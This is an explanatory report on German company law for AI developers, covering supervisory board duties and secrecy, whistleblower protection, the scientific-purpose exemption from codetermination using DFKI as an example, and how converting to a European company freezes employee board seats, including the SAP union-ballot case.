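Managers in a hurry may prefer that the supervisory board vote by email or telephone, but one member's objection prevents this unless the articles of association or the board's rules of procedure provide otherwise. On the eve of a launch, an objection can replace a quick sign-off with a discussion at which someone has to explain the test results.

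The Stock Corporation Act requires minutes that include the essential content of the discussion and the decisions, and each member can demand a copy. The Act contains no explicit right to record dissent. However, a member who explains a vote against the release at the meeting, and asks for the reasons to go into the minutes, has written evidence of the warning if the model later causes harm.

A single member cannot inspect the company's records or send in outside experts on the board's behalf, because both require a board decision. A single member also cannot stop a release, no matter how serious the test results are.

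Employee members can keep asking questions fairly safely. The 1976 Act forbids the company to obstruct them or to disadvantage them at work, including in their careers. Gieseke and Sick add that they may join a strike like any other employee. Shareholders cannot remove them early. The workforce or its delegates can, but only after a formal petition and by three quarters of the votes cast. The supervisory board can also decide by simple majority to ask a court to remove any member for grave cause, and giving the test results to the press might count as one.

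## Whose interests board members must serve, and what they may disclose

German law requires all supervisory board members, including those elected by employees, to serve the company interest (Unternehmensinteresse). That standard governs how they may vote on a dangerous product and which of the board's secrets they must keep.

### Two readings of the company interest

No statute defines the company's interests. The closest provision, Section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act, protects managers from liability for a business decision if they could reasonably assume that they were acting on adequate information and in the company's best interests. Section 116 applies the same standard to supervisory board members, but neither section lists the people whose interests count.

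The Stock Corporation Act of 1937 obliged managers to run the company for the good of the business and its workforce and for the common benefit of "people and Reich". Parliament dropped the clause in 1965, but the government said at the time that managers obviously still had to consider shareholders, employees and the public.

Many German lawyers see the company as a community of several groups, and hold that the boards must weigh all their interests without automatically putting any group first. Codetermination supports this reading, because Parliament would have little reason to give employees half the seats on a board if it expected them to consider only the shareholders. Leuchters and Gieseke (2023), in *Verschwiegenheit*, a guide to board secrecy from the Hans Böckler Foundation, argue that the workforce's interest is part of the company interest and can outweigh other groups' interests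 in a particular case.

The competing reading, which is closer to shareholder value, holds that a company exists to earn money for its owners over the long run, and that its boards may favour employees, customers or neighbours only as far as this serves that aim. Its defenders argue that managers who answer to every group can't be held to account, because they can justify almost any decision as good for somebody.

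Both sides can cite the German Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles and recommendations for listed companies. In its preamble, the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code expects both boards to take account of shareholders, the workforce and other groups connected with the company, but the stated aim is to secure the company's continued existence and its "sustainable value creation". Since 2022 the Commission has also asked boards to consider the company's effects on people and the environment. CMS's *New German Corporate Governance Code (GCGC 2022) adopted, featuring sustainability update* calls this the "inside-out" perspective, as distinct from how social and environmental factors affect the company. A board member can therefore cite the Code when raising harm to outsiders, but the Code still treats that harm as part of judging the company's best interests.

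The Code has limited force. Nonnenmacher, a former chair of the commission, points out that companies may depart even from its recommendations if they explain why. The preamble is not a recommendation. According to the law firm Heuking's *More with Less?* (2026), the duty to explain applies to companies with securities traded on a stock market, so an AI start-up owned by its founders and venture funds would not have it.

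The commission proposes deleting 13 of the Code's 66 recommendations and suggestions in whole or in part and intends to adopt the new version in autumn, according to its August press release, *German Corporate Governance Code 2026* (2026). The main changes that the law firm Heuking lists do not alter the definition of the company interest, though the firm welcomes a weaker emphasis on sustainability. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Konsultationsverfahren für die geplante Überarbeitung des Deutschen Corporate Governance Kodex*, object that the draft does too little to develop supervisory boards' work on strategy and artificial intelligence.

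### The same liability for every member

Since supervisory board members are not bound by instructions, unions and staff may lobby the employee members but cannot tell them how to vote. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, employee members are also held to the same liability standard as shareholder members. Nase and Neumann note that the two groups generally have equal duties on an SE's board too.

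Supervisory board members, like managers, bear the burden of proof, and each member who breaches the duty is liable to the company for the whole damage. This liability weighs more heavily on some members than on others, since a software engineer on the board can owe the same sum as a banker. The company can waive its claim only after three years, and only if the shareholders' meeting approves and no minority holding a tenth of the share capital formally objects. Claims lapse after five years, or ten if the company was listed at the time of the breach.

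If a company insures its management board members against such claims, they must by law still pay part of the damage themselves. Section 116 exempts supervisory board members from that rule, so a company can insure an employee member in full.

In a 2011 case about the internet company Ision, the Federal Court of Justice held that a supervisory board member with special professional knowledge must meet a higher standard of care in that field. The case concerned a lawyer, but the principle would probably also apply to an AI safety researcher, who would then be judged more strictly than a colleague from sales for failing to act on an alarming test result.

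Board members who abstain from a vote can still be prosecuted for the decision. In 2000 a committee of the supervisory board of Mannesmann, a telecoms and engineering group, granted large bonuses to managers as Vodafone took the company over. Klaus Zwickel, then head of IG Metall, sat on the committee and abstained, but prosecutors charged him along with the others. In December 2005 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the defendants' acquittals, holding that a bonus that brought the company no benefit breached the duty to protect its assets. The retrial ended in 2006 without a verdict, after the defendants agreed to make payments.

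### Voting against a profitable product

Suppose an AI developer wants to sell a service that copies anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio. The managers expect high profits. Internal tests show that users can easily bypass the safeguards, and an employee representative on the supervisory board fears that fraudsters will use the service to phone elderly people and pretend to be their grandchildren. Selling the service is lawful and needs the board's consent.

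The member may vote against the service for business reasons, for example because lawsuits, a later ban or angry customers could cost the company more than the service earns. The member has to read the test report and the sales forecast first, because section 93 protects only decisions made on adequate information. Members who do this are not liable merely because their prediction about the costs turns out to be wrong.

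The case is harder if the member expects the service to stay profitable whatever happens to the victims. Fraud victims rarely learn which tool the caller used, so they may never sue or complain. On the community reading, the member may weigh the victims' losses against the profit, but on the shareholder reading the member may count them only if they are likely to harm the company in some way. In practice there is nearly always some chance of that, since a journalist could trace the tool or Parliament could change the law. A vote against the service is therefore probably lawful on either reading, and a careful member would have the minutes record both the harm to victims and the risk to the company as reasons.

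A court would rarely have to decide the point, because an outvoted member causes the company no damage to compensate. A member risks liability only if the refusal succeeds and the company can show that it lost profits as a result.

The member must vote against an illegal business, however profitable, because neither board may approve one and the protection for business decisions does not cover breaking the law. If the developer adapted its service to infer employees' emotions from their voices and sold it to employers, it would violate the EU AI Act, which has banned this use since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

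The same probably applies to a product that could bankrupt the company. Section 91 requires managers to set up a system to detect threats to the company's existence early. In its 1997 ruling on the insurer ARAG, the Federal Court of Justice gave managers wide discretion but held that they breach their duty if they take business risks to an irresponsible degree. A supervisory board that knowingly consented to such a risk would struggle to show due care. If a failed safety test pointed to claims larger than the company's assets, a board member would have to oppose the release until the managers had reduced the risk.

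Board members can also breach their duty to the company by voting against a product, for example to win a pay rise, support a union campaign or help a competitor. A member who votes against every model because they believe nobody should build advanced AI is in a similar position if the company exists to build such models.

The hardest case is a developer that will run out of money unless it launches the voice service. Under the shareholder reading, a member who accepts that the company will fail and votes no only to protect outsiders would probably breach the duty. The community reading is only slightly more permissive, because the employees would lose their jobs and the Code counts the company's survival as part of its interest. A member who cannot vote for the service in good conscience may have to resign.

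Founders can change this balance through the articles of association. Section 82 binds managers to the limits in the articles. If an AI developer's articles forbade releasing models that fail defined safety tests, a member who voted against such a release would be enforcing the company's own rules.

### What counts as a secret

Sections 93 and 116 require supervisory board members to keep the company's secrets, including confidential reports and the board's confidential discussions. The duty continues after they leave the board.

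Leuchters and Gieseke explain that information the board discusses is confidential only if it is not generally known and the company has an objective interest in keeping it secret. Each member must judge this personally. A "confidential" stamp, a clause in the articles or the chair's wishes do not settle the question, though they are a reason to check more carefully. In a 1975 case involving the chemicals company Bayer, the Federal Court of Justice established that a company's articles can neither tighten nor relax the statutory duty of confidentiality.

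The judgment depends on the company interest, whose meaning is disputed. On Leuchters and Gieseke's pluralist reading, the staff's interest in learning something counts in favour of disclosure. They add that a member may sometimes need to discuss a board matter in public, for example to counter a damaging rumour. That argument would rarely cover an unpublished failed safety test, because few people know about it, competitors could use it, and the company has an interest in fixing the problem before others exploit it.

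Under section 404, a supervisory board member who discloses a company secret without authority faces up to one year in prison or a fine, and up to two years if the company is listed. The maximum rises by a year if the member acts for payment or intends to cause damage. Prosecutors can act only if the company applies for prosecution, and the managers may apply when the accused is a supervisory board member. If a member has exposed a launch, the managers responsible for it could therefore decide whether the member faces prosecution. For a GmbH, *§ 85 Breach of confidentiality* sets the same basic maximum of one year.

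Employee members who breach secrecy also risk losing their seats. In November 2006 the Stuttgart Higher Regional Court removed a member from a supervisory board for doing so, and a dispute about his job later reached the Federal Labour Court.

### Works councils, unions and outside experts

Employee members of the supervisory board may not pass secrets to the works council, even though works council members must also keep company secrets. The works council, however, may share secrets with employee board members. Many employee board members sit on both bodies, so they have to keep track of which one they learned a secret from.

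Leuchters and Gieseke suggest a lawful way around the confidentiality rules, which is for a board member to sit on the economic committee as well. This committee discusses the company's finances and plans with the managers and reports to the works council. There the member can ask open questions that prompt the managers to reveal the information themselves. For example, the member could ask "How do you test a model before release?" but not "Why did the March test fail?", which would disclose the failure.

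Staff meetings and unions have no special right to confidential information either. Members may report on the board's work at a staff meeting, and Leuchters and Gieseke encourage them to share whatever is not confidential. If a decision depends on complicated facts, a member may consult an outside expert or a union adviser, but must choose the person carefully and ensure they keep the information secret. An employee member could probably ask an AI testing specialist to explain a technical report in this way, but that would not allow the member to publish the specialist's opinion.

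A member of a subsidiary's supervisory board also should not take the subsidiary's secrets directly to the parent's board. The information has to pass through the managers of both companies.

### Regulators and the press

The Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz), in force since July 2023, makes an exception to board secrecy by protecting people who report breaches of law that they learn about through their work. The EU directive behind it expressly includes members of supervisory bodies. The Act covers reports of crimes, lesser offences against rules that protect life, health or employees' rights, and breaches of rules in listed fields such as product safety and data protection.

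The Act excludes some secrets, including classified information and what clients tell their lawyers, but not board secrets. A member may pass board secrets to the company's internal reporting office, or directly to an external one, usually at the Federal Office of Justice, if the member has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to expose the breach. A member who meets these conditions is not legally responsible for the disclosure, so section 404 should not apply. The protection would not cover handing over a folder of unrelated board papers.

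A member may normally go public only after an external office has failed to take suitable action in time. The member may do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, such as irreversible harm, or expect reprisals or the destruction of evidence. A member who leaks a secret to a newspaper first without such grounds loses the Act's protection.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, and this protection starts on 2 August 2026. It matters most for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. A board member who learned that the managers were hiding such an incident could report it to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a reporting channel in November 2025. A member who suffered reprisals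 at work would still rely mainly on the German Act, since a directive does not directly bind a private employer.

These laws protect reports about breaches of law, and the voice service in the example is lawful. If the board approves it, the member cannot take the test results to a regulator or a newspaper under the Act, even if the service is likely to harm many people. Leuchters and Gieseke note that managers can decide to release the company's information. A member who wants customers to know about the weak safeguards can ask the managers to publish the results, or try to persuade the board to withhold its consent until they do.

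## The exemption for companies with a scientific or charitable purpose

Some companies don't have to give employees board seats, regardless of how many people they employ. Section 1(4) of the Codetermination Act and section 1(2) of the One-Third Participation Act exempt companies that "directly and predominantly" serve political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic purposes. The exemption, known as Tendenzschutz, also covers companies that serve the aims of unions or employers' associations, and media companies whose reporting and opinions fall under the constitution's protection of the press and broadcasting. An AI research institute may well qualify, and a company that describes itself as a research lab might also claim the exemption.

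### Why the law makes an exception

The idea for the exemption goes back to the works council law of 1920, according to *Tendenzschutz für Unternehmen mit wissenschaftlicher Bestimmung in der unternehmerischen Mitbestimmung* (2016), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. That law gave works councils a smaller role in political, religious, scientific, artistic and military establishments. The Nazi government repealed it in 1934, and the German states began to reintroduce the exception in 1947. When Parliament gave employees a third of supervisory board seats in 1952, it left out such organisations. It exempted almost the same list of organisations in 1976 and 2004.

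The exemption exists for constitutional reasons. Codetermination draws on the principle in Article 20 of the constitution that Germany is a social state, while other articles protect the freedom of religion, the press, art and research. If a newspaper or research institute had to share control with employee representatives, they might push it away from the purpose that the constitution protects. The government explained the 1976 exemption as a way to let companies with political and intellectual aims exercise their basic rights. For a scientific company, the relevant right is the freedom of research in Article 5(3).

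The argument for the exemption is easiest to accept for an employers' association. Without it, an association that owned a publishing company with 2,500 employees would have to accept two union representatives on the company's supervisory board under the 1976 Act, even though unions are its opponents in wage negotiations. The conflict in a research institute would be milder. If an institute wanted to close its 150-person robotics department and spend the money on studying how AI systems deceive their users, employee board members might oppose the plan because it would cut those jobs, even if they thought the new research more important.

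Exempt companies do not have to give employees any board seats, but they can still have a works council. The Works Constitution Act applies to them except where it conflicts with their particular character, so a works council at an AI institute would probably keep its right of consent over software that monitors staff. But the Act's rules on the economic committee do not apply at all, so employees also lose that source of information about the company's plans.

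### What "directly", "predominantly" and "scientific" mean

Neither the Codetermination Act nor the One-Third Participation Act defines a "scientific" or "charitable" purpose. Most of the guidance comes from Federal Labour Court decisions about works councils, because the Works Constitution Act uses the same wording. Civil courts decide disputes about supervisory boards, but the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) sees no reason to interpret the terms differently in those cases.

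A company serves a purpose directly if its own activity pursues that purpose, not if it only finances or supplies someone else who does. A firm that only prints a newspaper for a publisher does not share the publisher's exemption, and a software company does not directly serve a scientific purpose by selling programs to universities.

The Federal Labour Court decides whether a company predominantly serves a protected purpose by comparing the resources the company regularly devotes to that purpose with those it devotes to everything else. Where staff are the main resource, as in most AI companies, their working time counts for more than turnover or profit.

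Courts define science broadly. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court described it as any serious and planned attempt to find out the truth. The Federal Labour Court adopted this definition in June 1989 and added that both basic and applied research count. Developing known methods further also counts, provided that the aim is to gain knowledge. A company that merely applies existing findings without seeking new ones is not doing science. In July 1998 the court confirmed that using scientific methods is not enough for the exemption.

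A team that invents a way to detect whether an AI model is hiding its abilities is doing science, even if it hopes to sell the method later, but running an established test on customers' models and sending them the results does not count as science.

"Charitable" has a much narrower meaning. The Federal Labour Court counts a company as charitable only if it helps people who are ill or in need without aiming to make a profit. The tax status gemeinnützig, which many non-profit organisations have, is often translated as "charitable" too, but it also covers research and many other public benefits. A non-profit that works on AI safety would normally have to rely on the scientific exemption, or on the political one if it mainly campaigns for new laws.

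### When research serves a commercial product

Some union-side lawyers have objected that the court's definition of science does not depend on who uses the results. A 1980s opinion from the research institute of the Hans Böckler Foundation argued that a company should be exempt only if its main purpose is to contribute to the development of science and outside interests do not determine its research questions, its methods or the use of its results. This test would exclude contract research. A stricter view required a company to pursue science for its own sake or for some other idealistic end, such as education. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, nobody seems to defend that stricter view any longer, and most legal writers follow the court.

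Before the 2001 reform of the Works Constitution Act, the German Trade Union Confederation proposed limiting the exemption to activities not characterised by an intention to make a profit. The proposal did not become law, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste knew of no similar initiative from the confederation in the years before 2016.

Doing commercial research does not automatically qualify a company for the exemption, because the tests apply to the company as a whole. A car maker may employ thousands of researchers who produce new knowledge, but it exists to build and sell cars, and its research serves that purpose. The same reasoning should apply to a company that trains AI models to sell access to them.

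It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the company puts its researchers into a subsidiary that only does research. Under the court's broad definition, such a subsidiary could argue that it directly and predominantly serves science, even though a sister company sells the results. Its opponents would reply that the research only supplies the sister company's business. If the subsidiary won, its researchers would have no seats on its board. They might still be represented on the parent's board, since section 5 of the 1976 Act does not exclude the staff of exempt subsidiaries from the group's employee count.

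### A non-profit research institute: DFKI

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is the best-known German non-profit AI institute. According to DFKI's *Company Profile*, it began in 1988 as a partnership between public bodies and companies, and now has about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students. The German parliament's register of lobbyists lists it as a GmbH (Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026)), a legal form that the codetermination laws cover. DFKI's annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), report an average of 747 staff in 2021, plus 511 student assistants and temporary workers. The 747 staff alone put DFKI well above the threshold of 500.

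An ordinary GmbH of that size would have to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board. DFKI lists 38 board members and the organisations that sent them, but lists none of them as an employee representative. Six come from the federal and state governments, four from universities and 26 from companies such as Google, NVIDIA, SAP and Volkswagen. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large research organisation, sent one, and the shareholder KIBG GmbH sent another. The KIBG member is Reinhard Karger, whom DFKI named as its spokesperson in 2023, but he holds a shareholder's seat.

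The size of the board also suggests that DFKI set it up by choice. If the 2004 Act required the board, the Stock Corporation Act would limit it to 15 members, given DFKI's share capital of €2.08 million.

The scientific exemption is the most likely explanation, because DFKI seems to pass all the tests. Its own work is research, so it serves science directly. It also develops product functions and prototypes, but applied research counts as science under the court's definition. In 2021, only €4.8 million of its €67.1 million turnover came from operations it classes as commercial for tax purposes, and purely industrial funding made up 9.9% of its order volume.

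More recent figures support the same conclusion. The public grants in DFKI's register entry for 2025 add up to about €71 million, compared with a total output of €93.8 million in its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. These figures are only a rough guide to how staff spend their time, but commercial work probably takes up less than half of it.

DFKI would have a weaker claim under the union-side definition, because companies that pay for research often influence the research questions. According to its 2021 accounts, DFKI planned to move part of its commercial business into a wholly owned subsidiary, DFKI Industrials. Whatever the motive, such a move makes it easier for the parent to remain predominantly scientific.

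### A commercial lab with a safety mission

A GmbH that sells access to its AI models is not exempt just because its articles of association commit it to developing AI that does not endanger people. Safety is not one of the purposes on the statutory list, so the company would have to show that its purpose is scientific.

The company has 1,200 employees in Germany. If 500 of them train and study models or support those who do, and the other 700 build products, sell them and serve customers, research takes up about 42% of the working time. The company then fails the "predominantly" test even if a court accepts all of the research as science, so employees get a third of the supervisory board seats.

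The result is harder to predict if 800 employees do research and 400 do everything else. The lab could argue that it spends two thirds of its working time looking for new knowledge, and that the court disregards whether research has a practical use. But its researchers mostly try to make models perform better so that customers will buy them, and its safety research makes those models fit for sale. A court would probably decide that the company directly serves a commercial purpose and that its research is a means to that end. The leading cases do not settle the point, though, and a lab that has raised a lot of money but has hardly any customers yet would have a better argument than one with a large sales department.

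An AI developer may make important decisions about its models while it still looks like a research institute and may be exempt. As it hires more sales and product staff, it may lose any exemption it had, but if the managers ignore the change, employees have to notice it and start status proceedings themselves.

Even if the lab is not exempt, the employee members of its board can cite the safety clause in its articles of association when they oppose a release.

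### A commercial lab owned by a foundation

A founder might give the shares in an AI company to a charitable foundation so that no investor can force the company to put profit before its mission. This does not exempt the company from codetermination, because the courts look at what the company itself does, and paying dividends to a good cause serves that cause only indirectly.

The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung owns about 94% of the share capital of the engineering group Robert Bosch GmbH, which nevertheless has a parity board. A foundation-owned AI lab with more than 2,000 employees in Germany would have to form one too.

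The foundation itself is outside both Acts because they apply only to the legal forms they list, which do not include foundations or registered associations. A research organisation that is a foundation and hires its scientists directly therefore does not need the exemption, whatever its purpose and however many people it employs.

### Do employee seats threaten a mission?

Under the exemption, an institute that exists only to study the dangers of AI can have 3,000 employees and no employee seats on its supervisory board, while a company of the same size that sells chatbots must normally give employees half the seats, unless it has chosen a structure that avoids this. German law treats employee influence as a possible threat to the institute's mission, even though many employees may have joined because of that mission.

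The main argument for the exemption is that a mission needs protection from everyday pressures, including the pressure to preserve jobs. Donors and founders who pay for research into dangerous AI want the institute to be able to drop a project when it stops being useful. Employee members of the supervisory board may find this difficult when the project employs the colleagues who elected them. Freedom of research also includes choosing what to study, so the state needs a good reason to make an institute share that choice with employee representatives.

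Employee members of a supervisory board could rarely outvote shareholder representatives who agree with each other, and they must act in the company's interest, which in a research institute surely includes the research. Union officials on the board of an employers' association have a real conflict of loyalties, but it is much less obvious that an AI researcher on an institute's board has one.

The exemption also relies on the owners to protect the mission, and they may not do so. Most members of DFKI's board come from companies that could profit from its research. If these members wanted DFKI to do more product development and less basic research, the ministries and universities could object, but the researchers would have no vote. Staff may notice such a change early, because they know which projects managers have cancelled and which results managers have decided not to publish.

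Many of the reasons for codetermination also apply to exempt companies. A scientist's dignity at work does not depend on whether the employer makes a profit, although the aim of controlling economic power matters less for an institute that sells little. Parliament could have followed the Works Constitution Act and removed employees' rights only where they conflict with the company's purpose. For example, employee members of the supervisory board could vote on budgets and the appointment of managers but not on research topics. This would be harder to apply than a complete exemption, because the budget often determines which topics an institute can study.

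The union confederation's profit test would probably have kept the exemption for DFKI and removed it from a commercial lab with 800 researchers. Employee seats matter more at the lab for the safety of AI products, because a company that releases models to millions of users usually affects the public more directly than an institute that publishes papers and builds prototypes. The current wording is least clear about research-heavy commercial labs, where an employee vote on a release could be most useful.

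## How conversion to a European company (SE) freezes employee seats

A commercial AI developer that cannot claim the scientific exemption can still lawfully keep employees off its supervisory board by becoming a European company (SE) early enough. The German codetermination laws do not cover an SE, so its employee seats depend on negotiations held when it is formed and on the seats employees had before.

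### Four ways to form an SE

Two EU laws of October 2001 created the SE. The SE Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2157/2001*, 2001) covers the company itself, and Directive 2001/86 covers its employees. Germany implemented the directive through the SE Participation Act (SEBG) of 2004.

Private individuals cannot found an SE. Existing companies can do so in four ways:

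- **Merger:** stock corporations from at least two member states merge.
- **Holding company:** at least two stock corporations or limited liability companies create an SE that owns them.
- **Joint subsidiary:** at least two companies or other legal bodies create an SE that they own.
- **Conversion:** one stock corporation changes its legal form.

Each route has a cross-border condition. For a holding company or joint subsidiary, at least two of the founders must come from different member states, or each must have had a subsidiary or branch in another member state for two years. A converting company must have had a subsidiary under another member state's law for two years. An existing SE can also set up further SEs as subsidiaries.

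A Munich AI start-up would usually choose conversion. As a GmbH, it would first have to become an AG, because only a stock corporation can convert. It would also need €120,000 in capital and, for example, an Austrian subsidiary that is at least two years old, for which the Regulation sets no minimum size. Companies can also buy a shelf SE, which is already registered but has no employees, though that raises other problems.

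### Talks with the employees

Managers who plan an SE must open talks with the employees, who are represented by a special negotiating body. Each country gets one seat on this body for every 10%, or fraction of 10%, of the workforce employed there. A company with 2,100 employees in Germany and 900 in France would have seven German members and three French ones. If a union is represented in the company, two of the seven German seats go to union representatives, and one goes to an executive.

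The negotiating body and the managers have six months to reach an involvement agreement, and can extend this to a year. The agreement normally sets up an SE works council, which the managers inform and consult on cross-border matters. If the two sides agree on board seats for employees, the agreement also sets the number of seats, how employees fill them, and what rights the employee members have. The company cannot register as an SE until the two sides reach an agreement, the negotiating body decides not to negotiate, or the time runs out.

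If the negotiating period ends without an agreement, fallback rules apply. In a conversion, employees keep the board representation they had before. In a merger, holding company or joint subsidiary, the founding company with the highest share of employee seats sets the level, provided enough of the combined workforce already had board representation. The threshold is a quarter of the workforce in a merger and half in the other two cases. Below it, the negotiating body can still decide to apply the fallback rules. The body can also accept fewer seats than before by a two-thirds majority, except in a conversion.

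These rules largely determine who has bargaining power. If a company already has a parity board, its managers gain nothing by letting the talks fail, because the employees keep half the seats. If it has no employee seats, the managers can refuse every request and wait six months. *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung in der Europäischen Aktiengesellschaft* (Gieseke 2024), a report for the Hans Böckler Foundation, concludes that the negotiated solution has never really worked, because employees can only lose rights in the talks. This slightly overstates the problem, since employees can gain an SE works council, and a company may agree to more seats than the law requires, although employees cannot force it to.

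### One board or two

The founders of an SE can choose between the two boards of an AG and a single administrative board (Verwaltungsrat), under which managing directors handle daily business. Managing directors may sit on the administrative board as long as they are a minority of its members.

The single board suits founders who want to stay in control. Teichmann (2022), in *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung in der Societas Europaea (SE)*, a legal opinion for a foundation that represents family businesses, explains that a founder can both chair the administrative board and be a managing director. The board can give the other managing directors orders and dismiss them at any time.

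Under section 21(6) of the SE Participation Act, employees keep their existing right to board seats even if a converting company replaces its two boards with one. A company whose employees held half the supervisory board seats would therefore have to give them half the seats on the single board that directs the business. Employee members could then propose further safety tests for an AI model, rather than only refuse consent to its release. Owners of such companies have a reason to keep two boards, so the single board probably appeals most to companies without employee seats.

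### Why later growth adds no seats

The directive is meant to protect the rights that employees have already acquired. Under its before-and-after principle, employees' rights before the SE is formed are the basis for their rights in it. Lawmakers worried that employees would lose their board seats when companies became SEs, and the principle prevents that in most cases.

The rule that protects existing board seats does not help employees who had none before the conversion. If a company has 480 employees in Germany when it converts, the One-Third Participation Act does not yet apply, so there are no employee seats for the SE to preserve. When the company later hires its 501st employee, the Act still does not apply, because the company is no longer an AG or GmbH. The SE directive contains no thresholds of its own. This produces the freezing effect, in which the employees' share of the seats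 normally stays where it was at formation, however many people the company hires.

The freeze also favours employees when a company shrinks. If an AG with 2,100 German employees converts and later cuts its workforce to 1,500, the employees keep half the seats. If it had remained an AG, their share would have fallen to a third after status proceedings.

### From 480 to 5,000 employees

Suppose an AI developer is an AG, registered after August 1994, that will eventually employ 5,000 people in Germany. It could convert to an SE at 480, 1,900 or 2,100 employees, or stay an AG. In the table, the company always has a supervisory board of twelve and follows the law, and its employees negotiate no extra seats.

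| German employees | Never converts | Converts at 480 | Converts at 1,900 | Converts at 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,900 | 4 (a third) | 0 | 4 (a third) | 4 (a third) |
| 2,100 | 6 (half) | 0 | 4 (a third) | 6 (half) |
| 5,000 | 6 (half) | 0 | 4 (a third) | 6 (half) |

When a company converts at 480 employees, they lose no seats and may hardly notice. By the time it has 5,000, employees have six fewer seats than they would have had without the conversion, including two for unions. An AI developer could grow this much in a few years, so its founders may decide whether employees ever get those seats while it is still selling its first product.

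Conversion to an SE can weaken employees' voting power even if they keep one-third of the seats. In an AG with one-third employee representation, the chair has a casting vote only if the articles grant one, whereas Article 50 of the SE Regulation gives an SE's chair a casting vote unless the articles provide otherwise. Under these defaults, four employee members and two shareholder members of a 12-member board could block a model release in the AG by tying the vote, but in the SE the chair could break the tie in favor of the release.

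A company that converts with a parity board keeps parity, but some voting rules change. The chair can break a tie on the first ballot, without holding a second, and the articles cannot remove this casting vote. The 1976 Act's three-stage procedure for appointing managers does not normally carry over either, so the supervisory board can appoint a manager by simple majority, which leaves employee members less time to object.

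### Limits on freezing

Under section 18(3) of the SE Participation Act, the managers or the SE works council can call for new talks if a "structural change" is likely to reduce employees' participation rights. If the talks fail, the fallback rules apply. The German government's standard example, from 2004, was an SE without employee seats absorbing a larger company that has them. If an AI developer without employee seats absorbed a robotics company with 1,200 employees and a one-third board, those employees would lose their seats, so new talks would be due.

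Hiring 1,200 robotics engineers one by one would have no such effect. Gieseke reports that growth in staff does not count, though lawyers dispute the details. The case is harder when an SE buys the robotics company and keeps it as a subsidiary. The subsidiary's employees keep their seats on its board, so the purchase does not take away any of their existing rights, even if the parent now makes all the important decisions.

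The directive also requires member states to prevent companies from misusing an SE to deprive employees of involvement rights or withhold them. Section 43 of the SE Participation Act bans such abuse in Germany, and section 45 sets a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine. The Act presumes abuse if a structural change within a year of the SE's formation deprives employees of these rights or withholds them and the company has held no new negotiations.

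Converting shortly before reaching a threshold does not fall under the presumption of abuse, because growth alone is not a structural change. Abuse would be difficult to prove in such a case, since the freeze follows from the directive's own rules. Teichmann thinks German law could add a presumption of abuse for cases where an SE without employee seats passes a threshold soon after its formation, as some other countries have done. He would let the company rebut the presumption and would rule out abuse if the employees had signed an agreement.

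Lawyers disagree on whether a company can freeze an unlawful lack of employee seats by converting to an SE, for example if it had 700 employees at conversion and should have given them a third of the seats but never did. Behme argues in *Venture More Co-Determination?* that it cannot, while others argue that the board's actual composition counts. The directive's fallback rules preserve national participation rules that "applied before registration", and the dispute is over whether a rule that the company ignored had applied. Those who favour the actual composition can point out that, under the Stock Corporation Act, a wrongly composed board stays lawfully in office until status proceedings end.

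In July 2019 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that if somebody starts status proceedings before the SE is registered, the employees are entitled to the seats that the law required before the conversion. The court did not settle what happens if nobody does. Employees of an AI company that plans to convert would therefore be wise to check whether it has more than 500 employees and, if so, start these proceedings before registration.

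### SAP and the union seats

The most important court case about the before-and-after principle concerned SAP, which had a parity board before it became an SE. The parties agreed that employees would keep half the seats but disagreed about how they would fill them.

As an AG, SAP had a supervisory board of sixteen, with eight employee members. The workforce chose two of the eight, the union representatives, in a separate ballot of union nominees. SAP converted to an SE in 2014. Its involvement agreement of 10 March 2014 provided for a board of eighteen with nine employee members, and kept a separate ballot of union candidates for some of the German seats.

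The agreement also allowed SAP to reduce the board to twelve from 2018, with six employee members. The first four employee seats would go to countries in proportion to their staff. The SE works council would fill the remaining two with its own members, one of them from a country that had received none of the first four. If Germany received all four proportional seats, only SAP's group works council could nominate candidates for two of them. Unions, executives and ordinary employees could all nominate candidates for the other two, and these candidates would compete in the same ballot, so the unions might win no seat.

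The unions IG Metall and ver.di challenged the rules for the smaller board, but lost in the labour court in December 2017 and the regional labour court in October 2018. The Federal Labour Court thought they were right under German law. But it was not sure whether the directive set a lower standard for all member states, so in August 2020 it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. In April 2022 that court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, proposed that negotiators should not be able to drop the separate ballot if national law made it mandatory (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022).

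The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), case C-677/20, issued on 18 October 2022. When a company converts, the directive requires the agreement to provide at least the same level of "all elements of employee involvement". The court held that these elements include both the number of seats and the procedures that give employee representatives their influence, as determined by national law. German law requires the separate union ballot in order to strengthen employee participation, so SAP had to keep it.

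The court found support for this reading in the directive's purpose and history. Lawmakers saw conversion as especially risky for employees' existing rights, and the treatment of converted companies was the main dispute in the negotiations over the directive. The German government was among those who feared that employees would lose rights. Talks could continue only after the negotiators added special protection for conversions.

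The court preserved the German rule and extended it to SAP's workforce in other member states. An SE must extend acquired rights to all its employees, so those outside Germany must be able to take part in the separate ballot on equal terms. Unions represented in SAP's foreign subsidiaries must also be able to nominate candidates.

On 23 March 2023, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) declared void all the rules for choosing employee members of the twelve-member board (*Unternehmensmitbestimmung in der Societas Europaea (SE)*, 2023). It did so because the rules had no separate ballot for union candidates, gave foreign unions no secure right to nominate, and did not let the whole workforce vote on union candidates.

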